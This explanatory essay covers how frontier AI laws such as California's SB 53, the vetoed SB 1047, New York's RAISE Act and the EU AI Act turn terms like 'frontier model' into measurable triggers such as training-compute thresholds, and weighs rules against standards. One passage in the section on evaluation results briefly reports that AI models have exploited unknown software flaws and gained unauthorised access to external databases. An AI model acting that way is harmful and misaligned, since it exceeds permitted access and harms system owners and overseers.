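# Turning legal and policy terms about AI into measurable technical criteria

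## Why AI laws need measurable criteria

Frontier AI laws place special duties on the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, because lawmakers fear that such models could contribute to mass deaths or other disasters. The European Union included such rules in its AI Act in 2024. California, New York and Illinois have since enacted their own laws, which John Bailey compares in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The laws rest on terms such as "frontier model", "systemic risk" and "high-impact capabilities", which cannot be measured directly. Someone first has to specify which observations or measurements will count as showing that a term applies, a step called operationalization.

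California law puts duties on the developers of a "frontier model". A company in the state that is about to train a new model would want to know, before it spends the money, whether the model will be one. It can't inspect the model, which does not exist yet. But the law defines a frontier model as one whose training takes more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), and the company can compare that number with its plans.

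The number applies only to general-purpose models, which US statutes call foundation models. AGORA's archive copy of the law known as SB 53, *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), defines a foundation model as one that is trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output, and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. The models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are examples. Such a model is a huge collection of numbers, called parameters or weights. Training adjusts these numbers repeatedly as the model processes data, and every adjustment takes arithmetic. One step of that arithmetic, such as a multiplication, is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. Training compute is the total number of these operations.

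The California definition is based on the total number of operations, regardless of speed. A cluster of chips that sustains 10^20 operations a second reaches 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or about twelve days. A cluster a tenth as fast needs nearly four months to reach the same total, but the two runs count the same. Totals and speeds are easy to confuse. For example, *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a comparison of state and international rules from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), expands FLOPs as operations "per second", which would turn the statutory total into a speed.

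*Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, written by the Institute for Law & AI soon after the 2024 veto of an earlier California bill, argues that nobody can comply with or enforce a rule about a category of products without a way to tell whether a given product belongs to it. Companies that are unsure whether a rule covers them may do too much out of caution, or do too little by mistake and face punishment. The uncertainty also harms the public through higher enforcement costs, more litigation and weaker protection.

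President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 contained one definition with a measurement and one without. The main definition described a "dual-use foundation model" as one with at least tens of billions of parameters that showed, or could easily be modified to show, high performance at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons. The order set no threshold for "high" or "easily", so a company could not tell before training whether its model would qualify, and two competent lawyers might disagree about it afterwards. The order told the Department of Commerce to write technical conditions. Until the department did so, anyone with the training records could apply a placeholder of more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for a model trained mainly on biological sequence data.

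### From purpose to consequence

Seven links connect the reason for a law to its binding effect on a company: statutory purpose, legal term, concept, proxy, measurement procedure, threshold and legal consequence. SB 53 is a good example because most of these links are visible in its text.

The statutory purpose is the problem lawmakers want to address. With SB 53, California's legislature wanted to track the frontier of AI research and alert the public to serious risks from "the very most advanced artificial intelligence systems", without burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. The legal term is the expression that determines where the duties apply, here "frontier model". The concept is what the term is meant to refer to, and it is the link drafters are most likely to leave unstated. In SB 53, it appears in a section on future revisions, which requires the state's Department of Technology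 to consider each year whether the definition still "applies to foundation models at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". In its findings, the legislature explains that the frontier matters because advanced systems could have capabilities that pose catastrophic risks, so the concept is fundamentally about what a model can do.

Capability is hard to observe, and it can't be observed at all before a model is trained. Lawmakers therefore used training compute as a proxy, or easier-to-measure substitute, because capabilities tend to rise with compute and developers can estimate it before a run begins. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* identifies a weakness in this approach, which is that compute is a proxy for capability and capability is itself a proxy for risk. Such definitions are prone to becoming less suited to their purpose, for instance when better training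 methods let developers reach the same capability with fewer operations.

A measurement procedure specifies what to include in the proxy's value and how to count it. SB 53 specifies what to include but gives no method for counting the operations. The total covers the original training run and any later fine-tuning (further training of a finished model, often for a narrower purpose), reinforcement learning (training that rewards good outputs) or other material modification. Including these later stages can determine whether a model exceeds the threshold. If the company plans a first run of 9 × 10^25 operations and then 2 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning, neither stage exceeds the threshold alone, but their sum, 1.1 × 10^26, does.

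The threshold is the value at which the term starts to apply, and the legal consequence is what the law then requires or prohibits. Under SB 53, a company counts as a "frontier developer" once it has started training a model on which it intends to use the threshold amount of compute, so it can qualify before it has used that much. When it releases the model, it must publish a transparency report with information such as intended uses and restrictions. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them, and it may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

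Each link can fail even if the others hold. If a law sets an exact threshold on a poor proxy, it will be clear which cases the law covers, but some of them will be the wrong ones. Lawyers call a rule over-inclusive when it covers cases outside its purpose, and under-inclusive when it misses cases within its purpose. California's legislature acknowledged in its findings that its law may prove under-inclusive, since models from smaller companies or models behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation.

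The Department of Technology must make its first recommendations for a replacement definition by 1 January 2027. The legislature wants any new definition to keep up with the technology and fit with federal and international rules. It also has three practical preferences: developers should be able to determine before training whether the law covers them, the method should be simple, and outsiders should be able to verify the answer. These three preferences favour measuring compute over testing capability directly, since capability tests can't be run before training and are hard for outsiders to repeat, but a definition could meet all three and still be a poor measure of danger.

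### Three uses of a criterion

The compute threshold determines who is covered. A condition like this, which brings a model, a developer or an event under a legal duty, is called a trigger. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) has argued for entity-based triggers, which are based on the developer rather than the model, for example on the developer's yearly spending on AI research and development.

Other criteria determine when a company that the law already covers must do more, and some of these are facts about the company, such as its revenue. In California, a frontier developer becomes a "large frontier developer" if its group had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. It must then write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Only large frontier developers face the civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, although smaller ones also have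 duties under the same chapter.

Other criteria of this kind concern what a model can do. Checking them requires model evaluation, which means giving a trained model tasks under set conditions and scoring the results. The tasks might include answering questions about handling dangerous pathogens or breaking into a simulated computer network. A capability threshold is the level of performance at which further safeguards apply. SB 53 sets no such level itself but requires large frontier developers to describe how they define and assess their own thresholds. The state can seek a penalty if a developer fails to comply with its own framework, but setting a lenient threshold and keeping to it does not in itself break the framework.

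Legislators have set the fewest numerical criteria for judging whether a company has done enough. The *FRONTIER Act*, a bill that Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026, uses the phrase "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as mitigation adequate to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. The definition gives no unit for measuring either the benefits or the risk. Independent verification organisations, private bodies that the Commerce Department would license, would have to work out how to compare them, and each would have to propose the benchmarks, metrics and methods it planned to use.

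The legislature sets the threshold that determines which companies the law covers, each developer sets its own capability thresholds, and under this bill a licensed private body would propose the tests of adequacy. These uses need to be kept separate because a measure that works for one can be worthless for another. For example, training compute is a fair way to decide which companies to look at, but it cannot show whether a model is safe to release.

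### The laws and their numbers

American legislators have largely copied one another's threshold for which AI models a law covers. In *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (Center for Data Innovation, August 2026), Michelle Lopes Maldonado compared the definitions and found the same threshold of 10^26 training operations in California, New York and Illinois, and in a federal discussion draft, the Great American AI Act. The EU's threshold is ten times lower.

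| Law or bill | Trigger | What follows | Status on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Over 10^26 operations; over 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data | Reports to the federal government | No longer in force: President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | Over 10^25 operations, or designation by the European Commission | Classification as a model with systemic risk; developers can contest the presumption that compute creates | Law since 2024 |
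| California SB 1047 | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million in compute cost | Safety duties, including a means of shutting the model down | Never law: Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | Over 10^26 operations; upper tier over $500 million in yearly revenue | Transparency and incident reports; a published framework in the upper tier | Law since September 2025 |
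| New York RAISE Act | Over 10^26 operations | Safety framework; incident reports within 72 hours | Law since December 2025, with amendments of March 2026 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Over 10^26 operations | Safety framework and compulsory third-party evaluation | Law since 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text | Over 10^26 operations; upper tiers by revenue and AI spending | Framework and yearly audit for "large" developers; licensed outside assessment for "very large" ones | Not law; a revised version has followed |
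| MONITOR Act | Release of an advanced model | Government approval before release | Not law |
| SAFE AI Act | Internal or external deployment of a model | Government testing against safety standards | Discussion draft |

The compute thresholds in the table have different legal effects. In California, any foundation model that exceeds the threshold falls into the regulated category. In the EU, exceeding the threshold creates a rebuttable presumption that the model belongs in the category, which the developer can overturn by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The Commission can also designate a model that is below the threshold.

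*Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* recounts how SB 1047's coverage changed while California's legislature was still debating the bill. The May 2024 version covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, as well as models that the developer could reasonably expect to perform as well as a 2024 model of that size. The second test guarded against under-inclusion by catching capable models that needed little compute. The final version covered only models that both passed 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in computing to train. The cost requirement guarded against over-inclusion, because as computing gets cheaper, a training run above 10^26 operations might one day cost less than $100 million, and the model would no longer be covered. New York's law also began with a $100 million cost floor, and it covered distilled models, which learn from the outputs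 of a stronger model. According to Maldonado, the March 2026 amendments removed both provisions in favour of California's language.

The July text of the FRONTIER Act has the most elaborate tiers. A "large" developer is one that, over the preceding 36 months, had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A "very large" developer had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion. Because each tier requires both conditions, a laboratory with no revenue stays out of the upper tiers, however much it spends and however capable its models are. The regulator could raise the thresholds by regulation to exempt developers that should not be covered, but only Congress could lower them to cover more developers. This fits the sponsors' stated aim. In Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*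 (2026), Representative Scott Franklin described the target as "the handful of companies" building the most powerful models.

Those figures come from the July text, which is no longer the current proposal. Representative Lori Trahan, who led the original with Obernolte, has since proposed a revised version without his formal support. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the revised version as the least prescriptive of the three serious federal bills, with no binding federal safety standards. It still relies on independent verification organisations, as does Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, while the SAFE AI Act draft would have government evaluators test models. None of the three would override stronger state laws, so even if Congress passed one, the company would still have to check its planned 1.1 × 10^26 operations against California's threshold.

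## Choosing between a fixed rule and an open standard

The company can make that check with a calculator because California's legislature settled the content of the test in advance. Lawyers call such a test a bright-line rule, and a speed limit of 55 miles per hour is another example. If the legislature had instead imposed duties on anyone training an "exceptionally powerful" model, the company would have had to guess how an official or a court would later read the phrase. That would be an open-textured standard, like "drive at a reasonable speed", whose content is settled only when someone applies it.

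### Vehicles in the park

The best-known example in this debate is a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, the legal philosopher Hart (1958) pointed out that the rule plainly covers a car, but it is less clear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates, toy cars and aeroplanes. Hart wrote that a general word has a "core of settled meaning" and a "penumbra" of debatable cases, which share some features with the standard case and lack others. Logic cannot settle the debatable cases, so a person has to decide them and take responsibility for the decision. Lawmakers can't avoid general words. Hart argued in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), that laws have to refer to classes of people, acts and things because nobody can govern a large group by giving each member separate directions.

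Hart added that human invention keeps producing new variants of familiar things. This is a particular problem for a term like "frontier model". The largest laboratories' flagship models are in the term's core, while a small model trained on a flagship's outputs and a product that combines several modest models are both in its penumbra. A numerical threshold makes the penumbra much smaller, but someone still has to decide which operations count as "training".

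The legal theorist Fuller (1958), in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, objected even to the idea that a rule has a settled core of clear cases. Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, retells Fuller's counterexample to a rule banning vehicles from a park, in which patriots want to mount a fully working military truck on a pedestal there as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle in ordinary speech, but it is far from obvious that the rule should keep it out. Fuller concluded that nobody can tell whether a rule applies without knowing its purpose. Schauer reads the dispute as one about formality, meaning how far a legal system should follow the words of a rule when the result looks silly.

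Compute thresholds will cover some models that the rules were not meant to reach. Suppose a developer uses wasteful methods and spends 1.2 × 10^26 operations on a general-purpose model that is no better than its competitors' models from two years earlier. California's definition would still cover it. Under the EU's presumption, the developer could argue that the model does not belong in the systemic-risk category.

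Schauer's theory starts from the idea that rules rest on generalizations, which have exceptions. DeCew, reviewing Schauer's book *Playing by the Rules*, gives two examples. A speed limit of 55 miles per hour is over-inclusive, because driving faster is hazardous in most cases but not all. A ban on drinking under the age of 21 is under-inclusive, because some people over 21 can't drink responsibly. Schauer does not regard such rules as defective. A generalization works as a rule only if officials follow it even where it fails, which Schauer calls entrenchment. A police officer who ignores the limit whenever a driver seems competent is judging drivers individually rather than enforcing the limit. Critics of the 10^26 line therefore can't refute it just by showing that it misclassifies some models. They also have to show that its mistakes are a bigger problem than judging every model individually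 would be.

### What each form costs

Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) compares the two in economic terms. Rules usually cost more to create, because the drafters have to work out the right content beforehand. Standards cost more to use, because people have to interpret them before acting and a court has to apply them to past conduct.

Suppose a rule costs 100 units to draft and 1 unit each time someone applies it, while a standard costs 10 to draft and 4 each time. The rule costs 90 more to draft but saves 3 per case, so the two break even at 30 cases, when each has cost 130 in total. The standard is cheaper for fewer cases (50 against 110 at 10 cases), and the rule is cheaper for more (200 against 410 at 100 cases).

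Frontier AI seems at first to suit standards, since few developers are covered and the technology changes every year. If five developers each face two questions a year under a provision, there are 10 cases a year, and a rule takes three years to break even with a standard. If the rule goes out of date every year and the legislature redrafts it at full cost each time, it never breaks even. Over five years, the rule then costs 550 and the standard 210, because a term like "reasonable" doesn't need redrafting.

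This result depends on two assumptions that may not hold. The first is that revising the rule costs as much as drafting it. If an agency can replace the number for 20 units instead of 100, the five-year cost of the rule falls to 230, close to that of the standard. The second is that there are few cases. A case here is any occasion when someone has to work out what the law requires, and most never reach a court. Every company that trains or modifies a large model has to work out whether the law covers it, including those the legislature did not want to cover, but only the few that are covered have to work out whether their safeguards are good enough. If 100 companies a year ask about coverage, even a rule redrafted annually at full cost is about half as expensive as a standard. The same arithmetic can therefore favour a rule for the trigger and a standard for the safeguards.

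The figures also leave out mistakes. If the rule puts one case in ten on the wrong side and each mistake costs 30, that adds 3 per case. The rule then costs as much to apply as the standard and never recovers its drafting cost. But people make mistakes under standards too. Kaplow argued that when people can find out cheaply what a rule requires, they are more likely to follow it than a standard that gets its content only after they have acted. A developer that misjudges "reasonable care" may have released the model before a court corrects the mistake.

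Kaplow also distinguished when a law gets its content from how detailed that content is. This matters for the 10^26 line because many of its errors come from its simplicity, not from its being fixed in advance. A set formula combining compute, benchmark scores and user numbers would still be a rule. It might misclassify fewer models, but it would take more work to draft and apply.

Standards also give power to the people who apply them. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviews criticism of how the EU uses the term "systemic risk", including the worry that, without defined benchmarks for high-impact capabilities, officials could make uneven or politically influenced decisions about which models to cover. This problem is worse because there are so few developers. Officials know which company each decision affects, and a vague term gives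 them more room to favour or punish it than a threshold set in computing operations would. The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, limits this discretion with a fixed threshold of 45 million average monthly users in the Union. The duties that apply above that threshold, to assess and reduce systemic risks, are much more open to interpretation.

### Reasonable care and company-written rules

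California's vetoed SB 1047, preserved in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), contained almost every form a provision can take. Its trigger was a rule, but its central duty was a standard that would have required developers to take "reasonable care" to avoid producing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon.

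The drafters gave courts four considerations for judging reasonable care:

- the quality of the developer's safety protocol
- how faithfully the developer followed it
- how it compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models
- how rigorously the developer had investigated and managed the risks

All four were "relevant but not conclusive", so a developer could do well on each and still lose. The third would have let the standard rise with industry practice without any amendment, but a careless industry could also have kept it low. The uncertainty could have been expensive, because the penalty for a first violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety could have reached 10 percent of the market cost of the computing used to train the model, or $20 million on a $200 million training run.

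The bill also required each developer to write a safety and security protocol before training began. The protocol had to state its requirements objectively and in enough detail for a third party to tell readily whether the developer had followed them. Requiring a developer to write its own rule gives the drafting work to the company that knows the models best, but that company also has a reason to draft leniently. To guard against this, SB 1047 required the protocol's protections to be good enough, if they worked, to satisfy the duty of reasonable care. SB 53 kept the company-written framework but dropped the general duty of reasonable care, which removed this safeguard.

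*Regulating Uncertainty* (Carey, 2025) similarly objects that the EU AI Act leaves private companies to decide much of what "systemic risk" means. In Carey's view, this looks like regulatory action but doesn't determine whether the risks exist or how far they extend. The criticism is stronger against the Act's duties than against the compute threshold that triggers them, since a provider that passes the threshold at least knows that it must notify the Commission.

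### From principles to rules

When knowledge is immature, lawmakers can also write standards first and replace them with rules later. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends this for frontier AI. The law would start with high-level principles, such as a requirement that developers reduce risks to an acceptable level. Regulators and independent third parties would closely oversee how developers comply, and governments would urgently build regulators' expertise. The law would become more rule-based as best practices emerge and regulators become more capable.

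Schuett and colleagues examined nine safety practices and concluded that lawmakers could already specify some requirements in detail, such as the categories of information developers should report. For preventing misuse, the researchers would have lawmakers specify only a goal, such as a certain level of resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards). They note that much work on getting models to refuse harmful requests had relied on training with human feedback, while newer research suggested that changing a model's internal representations might work better. A rule prescribing the older technique would have discouraged companies from moving to the newer one.

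SB 1047 included a path of this kind. From 2027, a state agency would have issued yearly guidance describing developers' duties in more detail, and developers would have had to consider it. The guidance would gradually have made "reasonable care" more specific without the need for lawsuits, although it would not have bound courts as a rule does.

Schuett and colleagues list seven assumptions behind their advice and accept that an approach that relies more on rules might be better if some of them are wrong. They assume that the risks are poorly understood, that safety practices are immature, and that developers are best placed to improve those practices but have incentives that diverge from the public interest. They also assume that regulators lack expertise and information, yet can judge a company's practices more easily than they can prescribe them. Finally, they assume that frontier developers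 are rich enough to cope with legal uncertainty.

The most important assumption is that the regulator can judge whether a company has met a principle. Under a principle, a developer might submit a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough. If the regulator can't tell a good safety case from a bad one, the company decides what the principle means. California's current law, SB 53, shows how the plan can go wrong when a legislature adopts only part of it. The law relies on company-written frameworks but gives no official the power to reject one as too weak, so it has the flexibility Schuett and colleagues wanted without the close oversight they thought it required.

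Schuett and colleagues concede that the assumption about incentives can support either detailed rules or principles. If companies can't be trusted with discretion, lawmakers should write detailed rules. But companies might also respond to them by following the wording while evading the rules' purpose, which favours principles.

According to Schuett and colleagues, US nuclear power regulation largely started with concrete rules and later modified them under a more principle-based approach, so principles do not have to come first. But in-house experts wrote those first rules, and AI regulators mostly lack such staff. Schuett and colleagues would consider starting with rules if adequate safety measures already existed, if people outside the leading companies could innovate comparably well, and if legal certainty were a key aim. They judged in 2024 that these conditions did not yet hold overall.

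### Presumption, rebuttal and designation

The EU AI Act combines a standard with a rule. Under the standard in Article 51, a general-purpose model belongs in the systemic-risk category if it has high-impact capabilities. The same article adds a rule that any such model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to have those capabilities. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes this threshold as sufficient but not necessary for entering the category.

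Article 52 sets out the procedure, which runs as follows:

1. The provider, as the Act calls the developer, notifies the European Commission without delay, and within two weeks at most, once the model meets the threshold or the provider knows that it will.
2. With the notification, the provider may submit arguments that the model's specific characteristics keep it from posing systemic risk, despite the compute.
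3. The Commission accepts or rejects the arguments. If it rejects them, the model stays in the category.
4. The Commission can also designate a model that no provider has notified, including one below the threshold. It may act on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. It has to find that the model's capabilities or impact match those of a high-impact model, having regard to criteria such as its size, training data, benchmark results and number of users.
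5. The provider of a designated model can ask for a reassessment after six months, if it has new and detailed reasons.

Rebuttal corrects over-inclusion by letting someone like the owner of Fuller's truck argue that the rule shouldn't apply to them. Designation corrects under-inclusion, but it makes the rule somewhat less certain, because a developer that stays below 10^25 operations can't be sure that it is outside the category. Hacker and colleagues argue that the Act may miss smaller systems that are deeply integrated into critical infrastructure, while catching compute-heavy models that few institutions rely on. In their view, the wider criteria for designation don't fully solve this problem, because they are still used to apply a definition centred on the most advanced models.

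### Safe harbours and rules that an agency may amend

A safe harbour also attaches a rule to a standard, but for the benefit of the company. The law imposes a general duty and then lists specific acts that will count as fulfilling it. SB 1047 had a small safe harbour for its requirement that developers give employees "clear notice" of their rights to report problems, a phrase that leaves room for argument. The bill presumed compliance if the developer either displayed the notice in every workplace at all times, with equivalent notice for new and remote staff, or sent it to all employees in writing every year and made sure they acknowledged it. A company could comply in another way, but it would have to defend its method.

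The bill offered no such safe harbour for safety itself. The EU AI Act does allow for one. Under Article 55, a provider that follows a harmonised European standard, which is a technical standard written at the Commission's request, is presumed to meet the duties the standard covers. If the acts listed in a safe harbour of this kind turn out to be inadequate, companies can keep performing them and stay protected until someone revises the list.

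In another mixed form, the legislature sets a number and lets an agency change it. SB 1047 would have required California's Government Operations Agency to update the bill's compute thresholds by regulation every year from 2027. The agency could not have changed the $100 million cost floor, which would have been adjusted only for inflation. In the EU, the Commission can amend the compute threshold and add benchmarks through delegated acts, which the European Parliament and the member states' governments can block.

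An American agency's freedom to define a statutory term depends on how clearly the legislature grants it. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* gives the example of a dispute over the term "small electric motor". In 2010 the US Department of Energy defined it as a motor of between 0.25 and 3 horsepower. A trade association sued, arguing that anything above 1 horsepower was not small. A federal court upheld the definition because it found the statute ambiguous and the department's reading reasonable. Since the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* decision in 2024, courts no longer have to defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, so a judge would now ask which definition fits the statute better. An agency that redefined "frontier model" without express permission would therefore risk having a court reject its definition. Congress can avoid this by explicitly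 authorising an agency to define the term, though a very broad authorisation would give unelected officials more control over which models the law covers.

### Who has to prove what

The burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence is inconclusive, as evidence about the capabilities of AI models often is. Suppose two models get the same mixed test results, and nobody can tell whether they match the most advanced models. One took 2 × 10^25 operations to train and the other 8 × 10^24. In the EU, the first is in the systemic-risk category because its provider can't rebut the presumption, while the second is outside it because the Commission can't justify designating it.

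| Form | Example | Who has to show what | Result if the evidence is inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | 10^26 operations in SB 53 | The state shows that the developer trained, or set out to train, a model above the threshold | The law does not apply |
| Open standard | "Reasonable care" in SB 1047 | The state shows that the developer took too little care | No violation |
| Company-written rule | Safety framework under SB 53 | The state shows that the developer departed from its own framework | No violation |
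| Rebuttable presumption | 10^25 operations in the EU AI Act | The provider shows that its model's characteristics take it out of the category | The model stays in the category |
| Official designation | Article 52 of the EU AI Act | The Commission shows equivalent capabilities or impact | The model stays out of the category |
| Safe harbour | Employee notices in SB 1047 | The developer shows that it performed the listed acts | The developer must defend its method under the general duty |
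| Rule that an agency may amend | Compute thresholds in SB 1047 | The agency justifies the new number; the state then shows that a model exceeds it | The existing number stays |

In all of these cases, the developer holds most of the evidence, including the training records and the full test results. A presumption gives it a reason to produce them, because its model stays in the category if it doesn't. Under an ordinary rule or standard, the state has to obtain the records before it can prove its case, so even an exact threshold may be hard to enforce against a company that doesn't disclose the relevant figure.

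## Choosing what to measure

Legislators can base a trigger on many quantities besides training compute, some of which are much easier for officials to obtain than others. In September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047, Governor Newsom asked for advice on how California should govern frontier AI. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) sort these quantities into four families: properties of the developer, costs of development, properties of the model, and the model's impact once people use it. They advise legislators to start from the purpose of the law. A legislature that wants to protect start-ups can exempt companies with few employees, while one that wants to prevent misuse could use models' scores on tests of dangerous abilities.

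They then add three practical considerations, which closely match SB 53's preferences for criteria that can be determined early, are simple and can be verified externally. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* applies these preferences to the terms "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The California Department of Technology took public comments on the definitions until June 2026. The table lists eight candidate measures, roughly in the order a developer learns each figure.

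| Quantity | What it stands for | When the developer knows it | Who else can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Ability to bear the cost of compliance | Before training, from last year's accounts | Auditors and tax authorities |
| Research spending | Scale of the developer's AI effort | Before training, from its budget | Auditors, if they agree on what counts |
| Parameter count | Size of the model | When it designs the model | Anyone, if the company publishes the weights |
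| Training compute | Capability | When it plans the training run | The data centre's operator |
| Training cost | Capability, and the developer's means | When it plans the training run | The seller of the computing, if the developer rents it |
| Evaluation results | Ability to do particular harmful tasks | After training, or partly during it | Outside testers with access to the model |
| Number of users | Breadth of influence and dependence | After release | Researchers, roughly, from surveys and public data |
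| Observed harm | The risk itself, so far as it has materialised | After the harm | Police, hospitals and courts |

### Where each quantity misleads

Bommasani and colleagues think that there are fairly authoritative methods for counting training compute, and that a data centre's operator may be able to confirm a developer's figure. That helps less when the developer owns the data centre. Compute is only a rough guide to capability, and models that handle images, text or sound need very different amounts of it. Training compute doesn't reflect how a company distributes its model or how many people adopt it. It also excludes the compute a model uses to answer questions after training, although some models give better answers when they have more time.

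Training cost depends on the price of chips as well as the amount of computation. Suppose a company rents chips that each perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, at $2 an hour. A run of 10^26 operations takes about 69 million chip-hours and costs $139 million, which is above the $100 million threshold in SB 1047. If the rent falls to $1 an hour, training the same model costs $69 million, which is below the threshold.

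Parameter count is easy to report but not very informative. In a "sparse" model, only a small share of the parameters is active at a time, so two models of the same size may need very different amounts of arithmetic. Small models can also be strong. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, Carnegie Endowment, 2025) gives the example of OpenAI's o1-mini, a 2024 model that was far smaller than o1 but could outperform many frontier models in coding and mathematics.

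Evaluation results are much closer to the misuse that worried California's legislature, and outsiders with access to the model can repeat a test. But if finding a dangerous capability would bring a developer under the law, the developer has a reason not to look for one. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider this especially harmful because the public relies on developers for much of what it knows about the risks. In 2025 they also argued that nobody could say with confidence which properties were dangerous or how to measure them. That is less true of hacking now. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a later Carnegie report, notes that models have found and exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to external databases. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, a study for the European Commission's research centre, proposes a trigger that combines capability tests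 with safety benchmarks, but describes those benchmarks as still in development.

User numbers track a different danger. In *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025) define reach as the number of people who interact directly with a model, and their main concern is bias. A slight slant in how a chatbot presents politics may have little effect on one person, but it could shift public opinion if millions use the chatbot, even if the model is far from the frontier. They do not think reach alone could plausibly cause a catastrophe, but they think milder harms are almost certainly happening already. User numbers are a poor trigger for a law about biological weapons, since one malicious user may be enough. Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, may not know how many users they have.

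Revenue mainly shows whether a company can afford to comply. Bommasani and colleagues caution against such general business measures because small companies, such as the Chinese developer DeepSeek, can build influential and potentially risky models. These measures can also cover a huge company in another industry that is only experimenting with AI.

Measuring observed harm requires no proxy, but a trigger based on it can't prevent the first disaster. Such a trigger also depends on people reporting what happened, and Bommasani and colleagues cite evidence of low compliance even where reporting is mandatory, as with adverse reactions to vaccines. A clean record is also weak evidence that a model won't cause a rare disaster. A model with a 1 percent chance each year of causing a catastrophe has a 97 percent chance of going three years without one.

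### Early figures are far from the harm

A developer knows its budget first, then what the trained model can do, and then who uses it. Each stage removes some uncertainty about the harm but leaves less time to act. Bommasani and colleagues point out that a developer can hardly follow rules about training data if it learns only after release that the law covers it. Test results are available before user numbers, but the weights already exist by the time of testing, and someone could steal them.

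The early figures also tend to be simpler to use, since comparing one total with a threshold is easier than agreeing on a set of tests. But test results can be easier for outsiders to verify. Outsiders with access can repeat a test on a finished model, while confirming its training compute may require them to monitor the developer's computers. External verification matters because a developer that alone decides whether a rule covers it may decide that it doesn't. Bommasani and colleagues mention earlier AI rules in New York, which may have had little effect for this reason.

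California's three tests need a fourth, which is how closely a quantity relates to the risk. Revenue probably does best on the first three, because a company knows last year's revenue before it trains anything, the figure is simple, and auditors can check it. But revenue has little to do with whether a model is dangerous. No quantity in the table does well on all four tests.

Bommasani and colleagues use more than one quantity and advise against using compute alone. They suggest that if legislators use compute at all, it may work best as a first filter that identifies, with little effort, developers who may deserve closer scrutiny. Legislators can set the filter's threshold low because the only immediate consequence of exceeding it is that scrutiny.

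Three months later, the legislature adopted only part of this advice. SB 53 defines a frontier developer by compute alone and uses revenue as a second measure for the upper tier. Because a company must pass the compute threshold first, the revenue test can't cover a large business that merely uses AI, but it also doesn't address capable models that needed little compute. A California State Assembly committee analysis records that amendments excluded models below the compute threshold and removed the Attorney General's power to adjust by regulation which developers the bill covered.

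### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording for an entity-based trigger covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Only work on broadly capable models counts, so spending $1 billion on ranking advertisements would not meet the threshold. They offer the figure as an illustration and would also consider a trigger based on computing expenditure.

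Ball and Ramakrishnan mainly argue that some of the risks don't come from any single model. A company might guard a valuable algorithm so badly that a foreign government steals it, or an employee might sabotage the company's safety systems. Two models can also be more dangerous together than apart. They describe a company that owns both a highly capable autonomous agent with no secret information about biological weapons and a much weaker model that has that information. A rule applied to one model at a time could miss this combination, as well as a system of several hundred small models working in parallel, each below the compute threshold.

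Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI with banking and medicine. US law regulates drugs product by product, and a drug that has left the factory rarely becomes riskier because of something its maker does later. The law regulates banks largely as institutions, because a failure in a bank's processes can suddenly make a safe product risky. Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI developers resemble banks in this respect, since a widely used model needs continuous monitoring. Under an entity rule, regulators also don't have to decide when an updated model counts as a new one, because the law can require the company to report at regular intervals on whatever it is training or running.

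A spending trigger does fairly well on California's three tests, but it is less simple than it looks. If a company spends $1.3 billion on AI, including $400 million on advertising software, only $900 million counts and the law does not cover the company. Someone has to check that split, and the company has a reason to overstate the advertising share. It could also spread its research among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already have ways of treating connected companies as one, and that evasion would be obvious in an industry with so few leading developers.

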